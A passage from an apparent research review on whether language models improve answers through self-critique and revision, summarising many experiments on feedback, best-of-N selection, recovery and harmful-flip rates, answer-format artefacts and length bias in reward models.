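| Trained critic's critique of a different answer | 0.55 |
| Critique by gpt-oss-120B, without special training | 1.49 |
| Trained critic's critique of this answer | 2.78 |

The gain of 0.97 points without feedback is small but unlikely to be chance, because the average draft score varied by only about 0.1 points when the researchers repeated the drafting. General advice did not increase this gain. The trained critic's critiques helped only when they were about the answer being revised, and its critiques of other answers were worse than no critique. Revising without feedback gained about two-thirds as much as revising with gpt-oss-120B's critiques and about a third as much as revising with the trained critic's.

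In *Judging in Latent Space*, Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured the failures that revision fixed separately from those it introduced. They asked Qwen3-8B Base to revise 240 existing answers from RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs for testing reward models. The original answers failed 897 of 1,973 criteria and met the other 1,076. In one condition, the model saw only the question and the answer. In another, it also read an evaluation by a judge that had seen the criteria. A different model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored the revised answers.

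Without feedback, the revisions met 54.1% of the criteria that the original answers had failed, and failed 5.2% of those the originals had met. With feedback, these figures were 78.7% and 4.7%. The share of all criteria met rose from 54.5% to 76.3% without feedback and to 87.8% with it. However, the model was revising answers from elsewhere, so this wasn't self-revision. Some of the gain without feedback may have come only from Qwen3-8B Base writing better answers than those it received. Comparing the revisions with fresh answers from the same model would have tested this.

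| Experiment | Measure | Change without feedback | Change with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, average of 34 models | Answers that pass, % | −0.1 | +39.7 |
| Scheurer and colleagues | Win rate minus 50% | +9.4 | +13.9 |
| Kim and colleagues, gpt-oss-120B as critic | Writing score out of 100 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Kim and colleagues, trained critic | Writing score out of 100 | +1.0 | +2.8 |
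| Yuan and colleagues | Criteria met, % | +21.7 | +33.2 |

RefineBench differs from the other experiments in several ways that could explain its result. Its problems are harder, and its feedback lists every requirement the answer failed, whereas the people who commented on the Reddit summaries named a single shortcoming. It also gives no credit for partial improvement, so an answer that goes from meeting five of ten requirements to meeting nine still fails. But the strict pass mark can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-R1's score fell even when the researchers counted requirements individually.

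The scorers in the other experiments could also reward improvements that no checklist item mentions. A second pass can make a summary fuller or a story smoother without targeting a specific fault, but such changes don't raise the score on a bar-exam question or a proof.

### The model's own critique

None of the comparisons so far isolates the effect of a model's critique of its own draft. Saunders and colleagues tested this with models they had trained to summarise one aspect of a passage, criticise the summary and revise it. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the setting is a video game, and the revision adds that the kingdom is in Minecraft and changes almost nothing else.

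Revisions based on the model's own critiques improved answers more than revisions without a critique, but only when the researchers sampled several critiques and picked the good ones. A good self-written critique can therefore help, but this doesn't show that an ordinary critique-and-revise pass would, because that pass uses the first critique the model writes. Both ways of revising worked better with larger models, and the small models didn't improve at all.

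Saunders and colleagues also found a possible reason why self-critique falls short. They compared how well models could recognise a flawed answer with how well they could describe the flaw. Larger models wrote better critiques, but the researchers saw no clear sign that the gap between the two abilities was narrowing. A model may therefore have useful information about its draft that is missing from its critique. If so, revising without a written critique could sometimes work just as well, as it did for the large models in Constitutional AI.

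The WritingBench experiment didn't test revision with the untrained Qwen3-8B's own critiques, but another test by Kim and colleagues allows a rough estimate. In that test, Qwen3-8B gained about 0.9 points more, on a 100-point scale, when it revised with critiques from the larger Qwen3-32B than with its own. If Qwen3-32B's critiques help about as much as those of gpt-oss-120B, which raised scores by 1.49 points, Qwen3-8B's own would raise them by about 0.6. That is less than the 0.97 points it gained by revising without a critique. The estimate combines two separate tests, so it is only suggestive, but it gives no reason to think the untrained model's critiques helped.

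Training can change this. The trained critic in that experiment also started as Qwen3-8B. It was rewarded highly when its critique identified a real weakness, the revising model followed the advice, and the targeted aspect improved. This critic raised scores by 2.78 points. Another critic trained from the same model, but rewarded for critiques that looked good on their own, raised them by 1.90, and one rewarded whenever the revision was better raised them by 2.11. The 2.78-point gain suggests that models of this size can revise better than they usually do, but need more useful critiques than they write by default.

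### Better critics and better revisers

A stronger critic can improve a revision only slightly. Kim and colleagues kept the draft and the revising model the same and replaced a small critic with a larger one, in five combinations of Qwen and Llama models. A judge rated the larger critics' critiques higher every time, but the revisions gained only 0.02 to 0.15 points more on a 10-point scale. When they kept the critique the same and used a larger model to revise, the extra gain was 0.31 to 0.56 points, and the revisions followed the critique much more closely. A larger model also writes better in general, so not all of that extra gain comes from following the critique.

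One of their examples shows how a better critique can be less useful. Both critics commented on the same martial-arts story, and Qwen3-8B revised it in response to each critique. The smaller critic suggested a former rival, a link between calligraphy and freedom, and an ending that showed the hero's effect on society. Qwen3-8B made most of these changes. The larger critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax, the ending and the dialogue. Its critique received a higher rating (9.0 against 8.3), but Qwen3-8B adopted only isolated pieces of it. The researchers chose this case to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

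Weak models may fail at even simple corrections when told what to fix. Scheurer and colleagues asked GPT-3 models to remove up to three specified offensive words from a sentence and leave the rest unchanged. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and the smaller ones at most 8.2%. These models are very old now, but the test separates fixing a fault from finding it, and unaided revision requires both.

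Feedback from a stronger model can nevertheless make a large difference. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested one guided revision on 200 medical and 200 scientific questions. Unlike Lee and colleagues, they tried to keep the marking criteria from the model that revised. The procedure had four steps:

1. A small model, either Qwen2.5-1.5B or Llama 3.1 8B, drafted an answer.
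2. A larger judge read the draft and the criteria and chose one to three items from a fixed list of eight general suggestions, such as checking facts or covering every part of the question.
3. In a separate call, without the criteria, the judge turned those suggestions into concrete feedback.
4. The small model revised its answer once, and an outside judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the revision against the criteria.

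The average score rose in all eight combinations of writer, judge and subject, by 1.1 to 22.8 points out of 100. Feedback from Qwen3-30B-A3B produced larger gains than feedback from GPT-OSS-20B in every matched comparison, even though GPT-OSS-20B belongs to the same family as the scorer. The gains are therefore unlikely to have come mainly from a bias shared by judge and scorer.

The criteria could influence the feedback only through the choice of general suggestions, so the model had much less chance to tailor its answers to the marking scheme than in RefineBench. But the judges were also larger than the writers and could contribute knowledge of medicine and science that the writers lacked. The experiment also didn't test revision without feedback, so some of the gain might have appeared without the judge, as it did in the experiments by Kim and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues.

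### Second attempts at equal cost

Answering the same question again from scratch doesn't raise a model's average score, because the new answer is as likely to be worse as better. Zhang and colleagues found that the average score of up to 40 answers per question stayed close to that of a single answer. So when unaided revisions score higher on average than their drafts, as in the WritingBench experiment, the gain must come from access to the draft or from the request to improve it.

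Extra attempts do help when something selects among them. The usual method is best-of-N, in which a model writes N separate answers and a scorer keeps the one it rates highest. Suppose that the scorer then compares this answer with the first of the N. The first answer was itself the best in 1/N of cases, which gives a tie, and in the rest the selected answer wins. If ties count as half a win, the win rate is:

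(N − 1)/N + 1/(2N) = 1 − 1/(2N)

Choosing the best answer would give a win rate of 75% with two answers and 83% with three, without any critique or revision. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, the Llama models wrote two answers per question, and their revisions had an average win rate of 72.6%. Choosing the better of two drafts could therefore have matched the revisions, if the same judge made both the choice and the final comparison. With a different judge for the final comparison, the best-of-N win rates would be lower because the two judges would sometimes disagree.

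A fair comparison therefore gives both methods the same amount of compute. A full critique-and-revise pass takes three generations, which use about as much compute as three drafts if all are of similar length. Choosing among the drafts also takes compute.

Zhang and colleagues tested best-of-n selection and guided revision on the same questions, but not with equal compute. Best-of-4 raised the average score by 7.8 points and best-of-40 by 17.2, while one guided revision raised it by between 1.1 and 22.8, depending on the combination of models and subject. The revision needed two answers and two calls to the judge, while best-of-4 needed four of each. The judge selecting among answers could apply the full criteria directly, whereas the revising model received only indirect feedback. The results show that both methods can work with a capable judge, but they don't show which makes better use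 of a fixed amount of compute.

Best-of-N is less useful when no such judge is available and the model has to choose among its own answers. In the Reddit experiment, the revision that text-davinci-001 picked from five guided revisions beat a random one only 56% of the time. Selection can still add to the gain from revision. It raised the win rate of guided revisions over drafts from 63.9% to 69.1%, but required writing five revisions instead of one.

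Madaan and colleagues tested whether Self-Refine's gains came from extra attempts. They had ChatGPT write four separate answers, and people still preferred the refined answer to all four. But Self-Refine could use up to four rounds of critique and revision, which takes more generations than writing four answers. On mathematics problems, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* found that a majority vote among independent answers beat a debate between copies of the model when both used the same number of answers, although debate isn't self-revision.

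None of these experiments isolates the effect of a single self-revision on open-ended tasks while holding token use equal. An experiment that did would have a model write a draft, a critique and a revision for each prompt. Separately, the model would use the same number of tokens to write as many drafts as it could, then choose one itself. An outside judge would compare the revision with the chosen draft.

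## Tests with answer keys

Scoring against an answer key doesn't depend on a judge's taste. In tests scored this way, revision usually corrects some wrong drafts and makes some correct ones wrong, and whether accuracy rises depends heavily on how often the first drafts were correct.

### Recoveries and harmful flips

Suppose a model's drafts answer a share *a* of *N* questions correctly. That leaves (1 − *a*) × *N* wrong drafts and *a* × *N* correct ones. Let the recovery rate, *r*, be the share of wrong drafts that revision corrects, and the harmful-flip rate, *h*, the share of correct drafts that it spoils. Revision then adds (1 − *a*) × *N* × *r* correct answers and removes *a* × *N* × *h*. Dividing by *N* gives:

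change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *h*

A model might have a recovery rate (*r*) of 30% and a harmful-flip rate (*h*) of 5%. If half of its drafts on 1,000 questions are correct, revision fixes 150 wrong drafts and spoils 25 correct ones, so accuracy rises by 12.5 points. If 90% are correct, revision fixes 30 and spoils 45, so accuracy falls by 1.5 points. Revision breaks even when the share of correct drafts (*a*) equals *r* / (*r* + *h*), or about 86% here.

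When a strong model gets most questions right, revision therefore helps only if it spoils very few correct drafts. At 95% accuracy and the same recovery rate, the model must spoil fewer than 1.6% of them to gain anything. The recovery and spoiling rates also differ between models. A strong model's remaining mistakes may be harder to fix, but it may also be better at leaving correct answers alone. On a benchmark it finds hard, a strong model has as much to gain as a weaker model has on an easier one.

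*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports the counts needed to calculate these rates for several open models. GSM8K is the set of school math problems from earlier sections, and BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage.

| Model and benchmark | Draft accuracy, % | Recovery rate, % | Harmful-flip rate, % | Break-even accuracy, % | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
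| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 35.0 | 19.1 | 65 | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5 | 48.1 | 4.2 | 92 | +6.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5 | 27.3 | 2.5 | 91 | −0.3 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 85.8 | 20.7 | 1.4 | 94 | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3 | 35.0 | 5.4 | 87 | −1.1 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong drafts, but the smaller one changed correct drafts to wrong answers more than three times as often. The smaller model still gained 25.5 points, because it had so few correct drafts to begin with, while the larger one lost 1.1. Phi-4-reasoning-plus came close to the worked example. It corrected 27 wrong drafts and made 31 correct ones wrong, a net loss of four questions out of 1,319.

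### The early negative results

Several early experiments reported large gains from revision on reasoning problems. In 2023, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* argued that the gains came from how the experiments were set up. Some researchers had used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. The model therefore never revised a correct draft, so the harmful-flip rate was zero and accuracy could not fall. Accuracy did fall when the model revised without the answer key.

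| Model and benchmark | Draft, % correct | One revision without the key | Up to two revisions with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 85.5 |

CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so the key alone could account for most of GPT-3.5's gain there. If the model had picked an untried option at random each time the key showed its answer was wrong, two tries would have fixed half of its errors and raised its accuracy to about 88%, close to the 89.7% it reached.

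Without the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell by half. The researchers suggest that asking for a critique pushed the model towards another option, since wrong options in this benchmark often look relevant. The request in their GSM8K example, "find problems with your answer", implies that there are some. Accuracy also fell when the researchers tried more neutral requests on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B, though the size of the loss varied with the wording. On GSM8K, Llama 2 70B's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 43.5% with one wording and to 58.0% with another. All these figures except GPT-3.5's come from samples of 200 questions, so GPT-4's loss of 2.5 points on CommonSenseQA is a difference of only five questions.

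Revision did fix some errors. In one problem, a host has invited 16 people and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come. GPT-3.5's draft subtracted the four absent guests and then multiplied by 0.75, which counted the absences twice. After a rather muddled critique, the model corrected the cost from $18 to $24.

The paper also found that a weak drafting prompt could make revision look useful. One Self-Refine task was to write text that included a given set of concepts, but the drafting prompt didn't clearly say that all of them had to appear. The critique step then looked for missing ones. When the researchers put the full requirement into the drafting prompt, GPT-3.5's drafts covered 81.8% of the concepts, compared with 67.0% for ChatGPT after Self-Refine's revisions. Revising these better drafts lowered coverage to 75.1%. Much of Self-Refine's large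 gain on this task therefore probably came from clearer instructions.

The researchers compared majority voting with a debate between copies of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. The debate scored 83.2% with six responses and 83.0% with nine, while voting scored 85.3% and 88.2%. A vote among three answers scored 82.5%, against 76.7% for a single answer. A critique-and-revise pass also takes three calls, but in the separate revision test it lowered the score of a slightly newer version of GPT-3.5 by 0.8 points. For problems with short answers that a program can compare, voting among three fresh attempts worked better than one critique-and-revise pass.

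Kamoi and colleagues surveyed research published up to May 2024 and also found no reliable evidence that a model could correct itself on general tasks through prompting alone, except on tasks unusually suited to revision, such as those with answers that break down into separately checkable parts. They concluded that the bottleneck was the critique, since models could often use good feedback when they had it. Several later experiments don't meet their standard for a fair test, which is to start from the best draft the model can write.

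### Results across 29 open models

Zhang's full results cover 82 combinations, or "settings", of 29 open models and three benchmarks. In the third benchmark, Corr2Cause, models again give a yes-or-no answer, on whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations.

| Benchmark | Settings where accuracy fell | Unchanged | Rose | Median change, points | Range, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
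| BoolQ | 20 of 28 | 0 | 8 | −0.6 | −60.9 to +1.7 |
| GSM8K | 10 of 28 | 2 | 16 | +0.1 | −12.1 to +25.5 |
| Corr2Cause | 9 of 26 | 3 | 14 | +0.1 | −41.2 to +27.6 |

The typical revision hardly changed accuracy. BoolQ had the most losses, which fits the identity, because nearly all the models started there at 80% to 91% accuracy. But the largest Qwen-based DeepSeek-R1 model also started high on GSM8K and still improved, from 87.2% to 90.3%.

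The most extreme changes may have little to do with reasoning. Devstral 2 fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ, well below chance for yes-or-no questions. On Corr2Cause, three models all scored exactly 84.77% before revision, which suggests that they gave the same answer, presumably "no", to every question. Qwen3-Coder's rise from 56.1% to 83.7% on that benchmark may therefore just reflect more "no" answers. The revision prompt included a question about whether the statements really supported the claim, which may have encouraged this.

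Prompt wording affected both recoveries and harmful flips. Zhang had 11 models revise the same BoolQ drafts under five instructions, ranging from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to change it. Average accuracy fell under all five. It fell least with a neutral request to double-check the answer and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Stronger encouragement to change answers added more harmful flips than recoveries.

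Zhang also trained small classifiers to decide from the draft alone whether the model should revise it. The classifiers' inputs included the model's confidence and whether the draft contained a readable final answer. The classifiers have to predict whether revision will help, which is harder than predicting whether the draft is wrong, because many wrong drafts stay wrong after revision.

| Model and benchmark | Keep every draft, % correct | Revise every draft | Let the classifier choose |
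|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, BoolQ | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |

In the first row, the classifier made a harmful procedure useful. In the second, nearly all of the gain came from revision itself, and in the third, the classifier eliminated the whole gain. Zhang then used a rule to pick one of the three policies for each setting, but the chosen policy still scored below the original drafts in 10 of the 82 settings. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records don't always show that the test questions were separate from those used to build the classifier. A developer would also need questions with known answers to train a classifier.

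### Tasks that a model can check

Stav and colleagues found much larger gains on satisfiability (SAT) problems, a task chosen because answers are easy to check. The model receives a logical formula such as "(A or B) and (not A or C)" and must assign true or false to each variable so that the whole formula is true. Finding a solution to a long formula can be very hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. The other benchmarks in the table are BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which require expert knowledge. Each pair of numbers shows percentage accuracy before and after revision.

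| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 / 65.0 | 17.0 / 25.7 | 27.8 / 26.5 | 9.5 / 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 / 93.6 | 28.8 / 31.9 | 35.0 / 34.5 | 11.0 / 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 / 92.7 | 35.3 / 47.0 | 39.0 / 42.8 | 13.5 / 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 / 82.9 | 38.2 / 43.4 | 42.0 / 47.8 | 16.5 / 23.5 |
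| Gemini Pro | 97.0 / 100 | 80.9 / 82.3 | 84.0 / 85.1 | 34.2 / 35.4 |

On SAT, Mistral Large corrected half of its wrong drafts and made only 6% of its correct ones wrong. A strong model can still gain from revision. On BBEH's open questions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview (the version used for SAT and BBEH) corrected only 9% of its wrong answers but made 0.5% of its correct ones wrong.

On HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 11% of the questions correctly at first, and revision made about three-quarters of those answers wrong. Accuracy still rose slightly because revision also corrected 12% of the wrong drafts, which were far more numerous. The gain wasn't statistically significant, and the pattern looks more like guessing again than finding mistakes.

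To test whether ease of checking explains the gains, Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate BBEH's sub-tasks for verifiability and for the amount of reasoning they require. The average gain from revision correlated with both, at 0.65 for verifiability and 0.54 for reasoning. Revision helped little or made answers worse on sub-tasks rated low on both, such as recommending a film. Both correlations rely on ratings by models and cover only this benchmark.

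The researchers also tested word games, which have a score but no single correct move. In Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to target words, and wrong guesses lower the score. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved. When a model changes almost everything it is asked to review, it is probably responding to the request to revise rather than to faults in the drafts.

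### When a readable answer passes for a correction

A scoring program usually looks for a marker, such as a line beginning with "####", and scores the answer as wrong if the marker is missing. A model might work out the right number but reach its length limit before writing the marker. If it then writes the marker in the second turn, the program counts a recovery, even though the number is the same.

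Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured how often this happens. They divided the total change in accuracy into three parts:

total change = change where both answers were readable + gains from answers that became readable − losses from answers that became unreadable

They call the first part the content margin and the other two the format margins. The table shows some of their results in percentage points, with the format margins combined. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and TriviaQA is a set of short factual questions.

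| Model and benchmark | Total change | Content | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, MMLU | +14.5 | +0.7 | +13.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, MMLU | +10.5 | 0.0 | +10.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B, MMLU | +4.0 | 0.0 | +4.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | +10.3 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, TriviaQA | +3.3 | +3.0 | +0.3 |

Almost all of the large gains came from format. The smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, changed readable answers fairly often, but usually for the worse, except on TriviaQA, where they made small gains in content. Two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, gained between 8.0 and 27.5 points, none of it from content. However, up to half of their drafts were unreadable, so the content margin covers only part of their answers.

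Format problems can also make revision look harmful. With an early set of prompts, revision lowered the 2B model's MMLU score by 5.3 points, because the revisions often hit the length limit before reaching the final answer. After Chen and colleagues rewrote the prompts and raised the length limits, most of the unreadable answers were drafts, and revision raised the model's score by 8.0 points.

A revision may make an answer readable and also change it, so the split alone doesn't prove that the model had the answer all along. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the text of each draft and revision, added a short phrase asking for the final answer, and allowed the model to continue only with a valid option or number, which made every answer readable. In the six tests where at least 8% of drafts had been unreadable, this removed 55% to 85% of the gap between the total change and the content margin.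 The 9B model's gain on MMLU shrank from 14.5 points to 5.3. The remaining gain may be real correction or an effect of asking for the answer once more.

The same problem may explain why Llama 3.1 8B started at only 17.4% on GSM8K in Zhang's experiment. That score is suspiciously low, given that Llama 2 70B, an older model, scored 62% in the 2023 experiments. Other models in Zhang's results also started implausibly low, including Gemma 3 27B at 21.2% and Qwen2.5 72B at 40.9%, while most of the models trained to reason at length scored above 70%. Something about the drafting procedure probably lowered many models' starting scores.

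Unreadable answers are only one possible cause of a low starting score. Zhang rechecked the individual GSM8K records for two models, including OLMo 3 7B, which started at 40.4% even though only 18 of its 1,319 drafts were unreadable. Its replies were limited to 256 tokens, so some may have stopped in the middle of a calculation, and the marking program might then have taken an intermediate number as the answer. Chen and colleagues' method would count such a draft as readable. In *FAER* (2026), changing only the program that read the answers raised the measured GSM8K accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B. Zhang didn't publish a similar recheck for Llama 3.1 8B, so the cause of its low score remains unknown.

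The low starting accuracy matters because, by the identity, the gain depends on it. With the same recovery and harmful-flip rates but a starting accuracy of 80%, Llama 3.1 8B would have lost about 8 points instead of gaining 25.5. The rates would probably have differed too, but the reported gain is a poor guide to how revision affects a model whose first attempt went properly.

In *FAER*, changing only the format instruction in the prompt, with no revision, flipped 27 of 512 answers from wrong to correct and 31 from correct to wrong. Small numbers of recoveries and harmful flips after revision therefore don't show that a model has reconsidered anything.

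### Room to reason in the second turn

A short reply limit can also prevent real corrections. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, had four small open models answer multiple-choice questions, then told them "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" whether or not the answer was right. After each reply, Lee read the model's choice from the probabilities it gave to the letters A to D, so every answer was readable. The table compares replies of at most 96 tokens with replies of up to 1,024. ARC is a set of school science questions.

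| Model and benchmark | Reply limit, tokens | Recovery rate, % | Harmful-flip rate, % | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 12.3 | 8.4 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 43.2 | 13.6 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 21.8 | 13.0 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 43.1 | 12.6 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 21.3 | 3.6 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 49.6 | 3.6 | +3.9 |

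The longer limit led to many more recoveries but had much less effect on harmful flips. Starting accuracy still mattered. OLMo 2 7B started at 76.6% on ARC, slightly above its break-even accuracy of 74.2%, and lost 1.2 points even with the longer limit, although a loss that small could be chance.

These gains overstate what self-revision would add in ordinary use. The models had to choose a letter in the first turn without any reasoning, so the second turn was their first chance to work through the question. By Kamoi and colleagues' standard, the models should have been allowed to reason in the first turn too. The user's expression of doubt also differs from a request for self-critique, though it contains no information about the answer.

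Models allowed to write out their reasoning can correct mistakes before they finish a draft. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that when errors were planted in the reasoning of open models, the models often corrected them within the same reply. This leaves fewer easy mistakes for a later revision to fix.

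### Training a model to revise

The experiments above use prompts alone, but training can teach revision directly. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced SCoRe, a method that rewards a model for improving on its own first attempt. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B with their own version of it. Each model answered a question, was told that its solution might contain an error, and answered again. The first stage of training rewarded only the second answer and penalized the first for straying from what the original model would have written. The second stage rewarded both answers. It also added a bonus of ten times the normal reward for a recovery and an equally large penalty for a harmful flip.

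Abbasloo and Cheng gave the models a harder test than plain revision. Each model wrote an argument against its own first answer and then chose a final one. The table shows average accuracy over nine benchmarks.

| Model | First answer, % correct | Final answer, % correct | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before SCoRe | 53.3 | 50.0 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, after SCoRe | 55.3 | 53.2 | −2.1 |
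| Gemma 2 9B, before SCoRe | 27.0 | 19.9 | −7.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, after SCoRe | 32.9 | 31.5 | −1.4 |

SCoRe improved both the first and second answers and narrowed the gap between them, but the second was still worse. In another test by Abbasloo and Cheng, Qwen3-8B gave up a correct answer on 12.2% of questions after SCoRe training, up from 10.3% before. They conclude that SCoRe made the models better at answering but not at telling a good objection from a bad one. A SCoRe-trained model might still do better at the plain revision it practised, which this comparison doesn't measure.

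### Open-ended answers

The accuracy identity also applies to open-ended answers if a scorer breaks them into criteria that are either met or not. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, revision without feedback raised the share of criteria met by about 22 points. If the answers had already met 95% of their criteria, revision with the same recovery and harmful-flip rates would have lowered that share by about 2 points.

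Recovery and harmful-flip rates from mathematics or multiple-choice tests don't carry over directly to essays, because an essay can contain dozens of claims and a revision may fix one while spoiling another. Someone comparing the two versions as wholes might prefer the revision because it is clearer and miss that a correct date has become wrong. Harmful flips are common enough in tests with answer keys to justify checking the facts in a revised essay separately.

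The link with verifiability is more likely to hold. A model can check whether an email mentions the deadline or stays under 100 words, much as it can check a proposed solution to a SAT problem. It has no such check for a fact it remembers wrongly. Even *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* allowed that revision might improve style or safety, because models may judge those better than their own reasoning. Stav and colleagues did not test long-form writing or summaries.

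Even if revising doesn't improve a model's math answers, it might improve a letter the model writes. Measuring that improvement requires a judge or a human reader, and a judge may be biased toward longer answers.

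## How revised answers change in length, and how scorers respond

A judge that favours longer answers will overrate a revision only if the revision is longer than its draft. Revisions are often longer, but there are few published word counts for a critique-and-revise pass on open-ended prompts. Most available figures come from similar procedures, such as improving someone else's text or answering again after an objection.

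### Longer and shorter revisions

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, repeated five of the Self-Refine tasks and examined what changed between rounds. When the task was to write a sentence containing given concepts, the model mostly extended its previous sentence, often ignoring the critique, and its score kept rising. Extending a sentence keeps every concept already in it, so its coverage can't fall. On the code task, the revisions only made variable names longer and more descriptive.

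The same models showed little preference for their own revisions. When Jiang and colleagues had them choose between an earlier and a later version, they picked the later one 59% of the time for sentiment reversal, 52% for dialogue and 47% for acronyms. In the original Self-Refine experiments, GPT-4 preferred the final dialogue replies to the drafts 60% to 75% of the time. The two comparisons used different models and rounds, but the weak preference Jiang and colleagues found is what one would expect if many revisions were longer but not clearly better.

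In *More is More*, Santagata and De Nobili (2024) asked Mistral 7B to improve summaries that it or others had written, and it made them longer in 59% to 75% of cases.

*Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) gives median answer lengths for eight OpenAI models that answered multiple-choice questions, then answered again after a rebuttal. Counting each reasoning setting separately, the second answer was longer in 29 of 34 comparisons. In one scenario, GPT-5's median at its highest setting rose from 184 to 386 characters, while GPT-4.1's fell from 1,432 to 1,140. Some of the added text may be a reply to the rebuttal, which a self-revision would have no reason to include.

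Scorers can also prefer a revised text that is shorter than the original. In *CLEAR* (2025), models rewrote argumentative texts and cut their average length by 16%, from about 2,116 characters to 1,779. The rewritten version won 79% of comparisons, which a bias towards longer texts can't explain. However, the models were given the texts to edit, and these may have had more to cut than a typical model's draft.

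### Why critiques tend to add

Critiques probably lengthen answers because omissions are easier to identify than unnecessary material. A model can find an omission by comparing the answer with the question, as in the pasta example, but it has to judge what the reader wouldn't miss before calling a sentence unnecessary. Omissions are also easier to fix, since the model can add a sentence without changing the rest. This explanation is an inference that none of the studies here tests directly.

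In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), revisions based on experts' critiques mainly changed the structure of answers, for example by adding summaries and tables. The researchers drew five criteria from those critiques. One is clarity and brevity, and the others are depth, organisation, summaries or comparison tables, and citations. Revising an answer to meet all five will usually make it longer.

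People also write more after feedback. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) studied 20,000 peer reviews for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, where some reviewers received comments on their reviews from a language model. Reviewers who then updated their reviews added 80 words on average, while those who didn't update added 2. But reviewers who chose to update may have been more diligent anyway. The difference between reviewers randomly selected to receive feedback and the rest, which is a fairer comparison, was about 14 words.

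Asking a model to "improve" an answer may encourage it to add text. Santagata and De Nobili describe earlier experiments in which people changed designs more often by adding than by removing, and this tendency was stronger when they were told to improve the design than when they were told to worsen it. Researchers could test whether this explanation applies to self-revision by labeling each point in a critique as a request to add, cut or replace something, then comparing the labels with the change in word count.

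### Reward models

Reward models have often scored longer answers higher. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) used ten reward models to score concise, ordinary and detailed answers from GPT-4. All ten gave the concise answers the lowest average score and the detailed answers the highest. But the detailed answers also contained more information, so this result alone doesn't show a bias toward length.

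Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran a cleaner test on the GSM8K school mathematics problems. They had Llama 3.1 8B solve each problem 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct solution to be two to three times as long without changing the answer, which raised the average to 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

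| Reward model | Concise correct solution, % | Verbose correct solution, % | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5 | 83.7 | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | −7.5 |

DeBERTa couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar, but it usually chose the correct solution when it was much longer. The four newer models did worse on verbose solutions. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for longer answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected. Some of the rewrites may also have introduced mistakes, which a good reward model should penalise.

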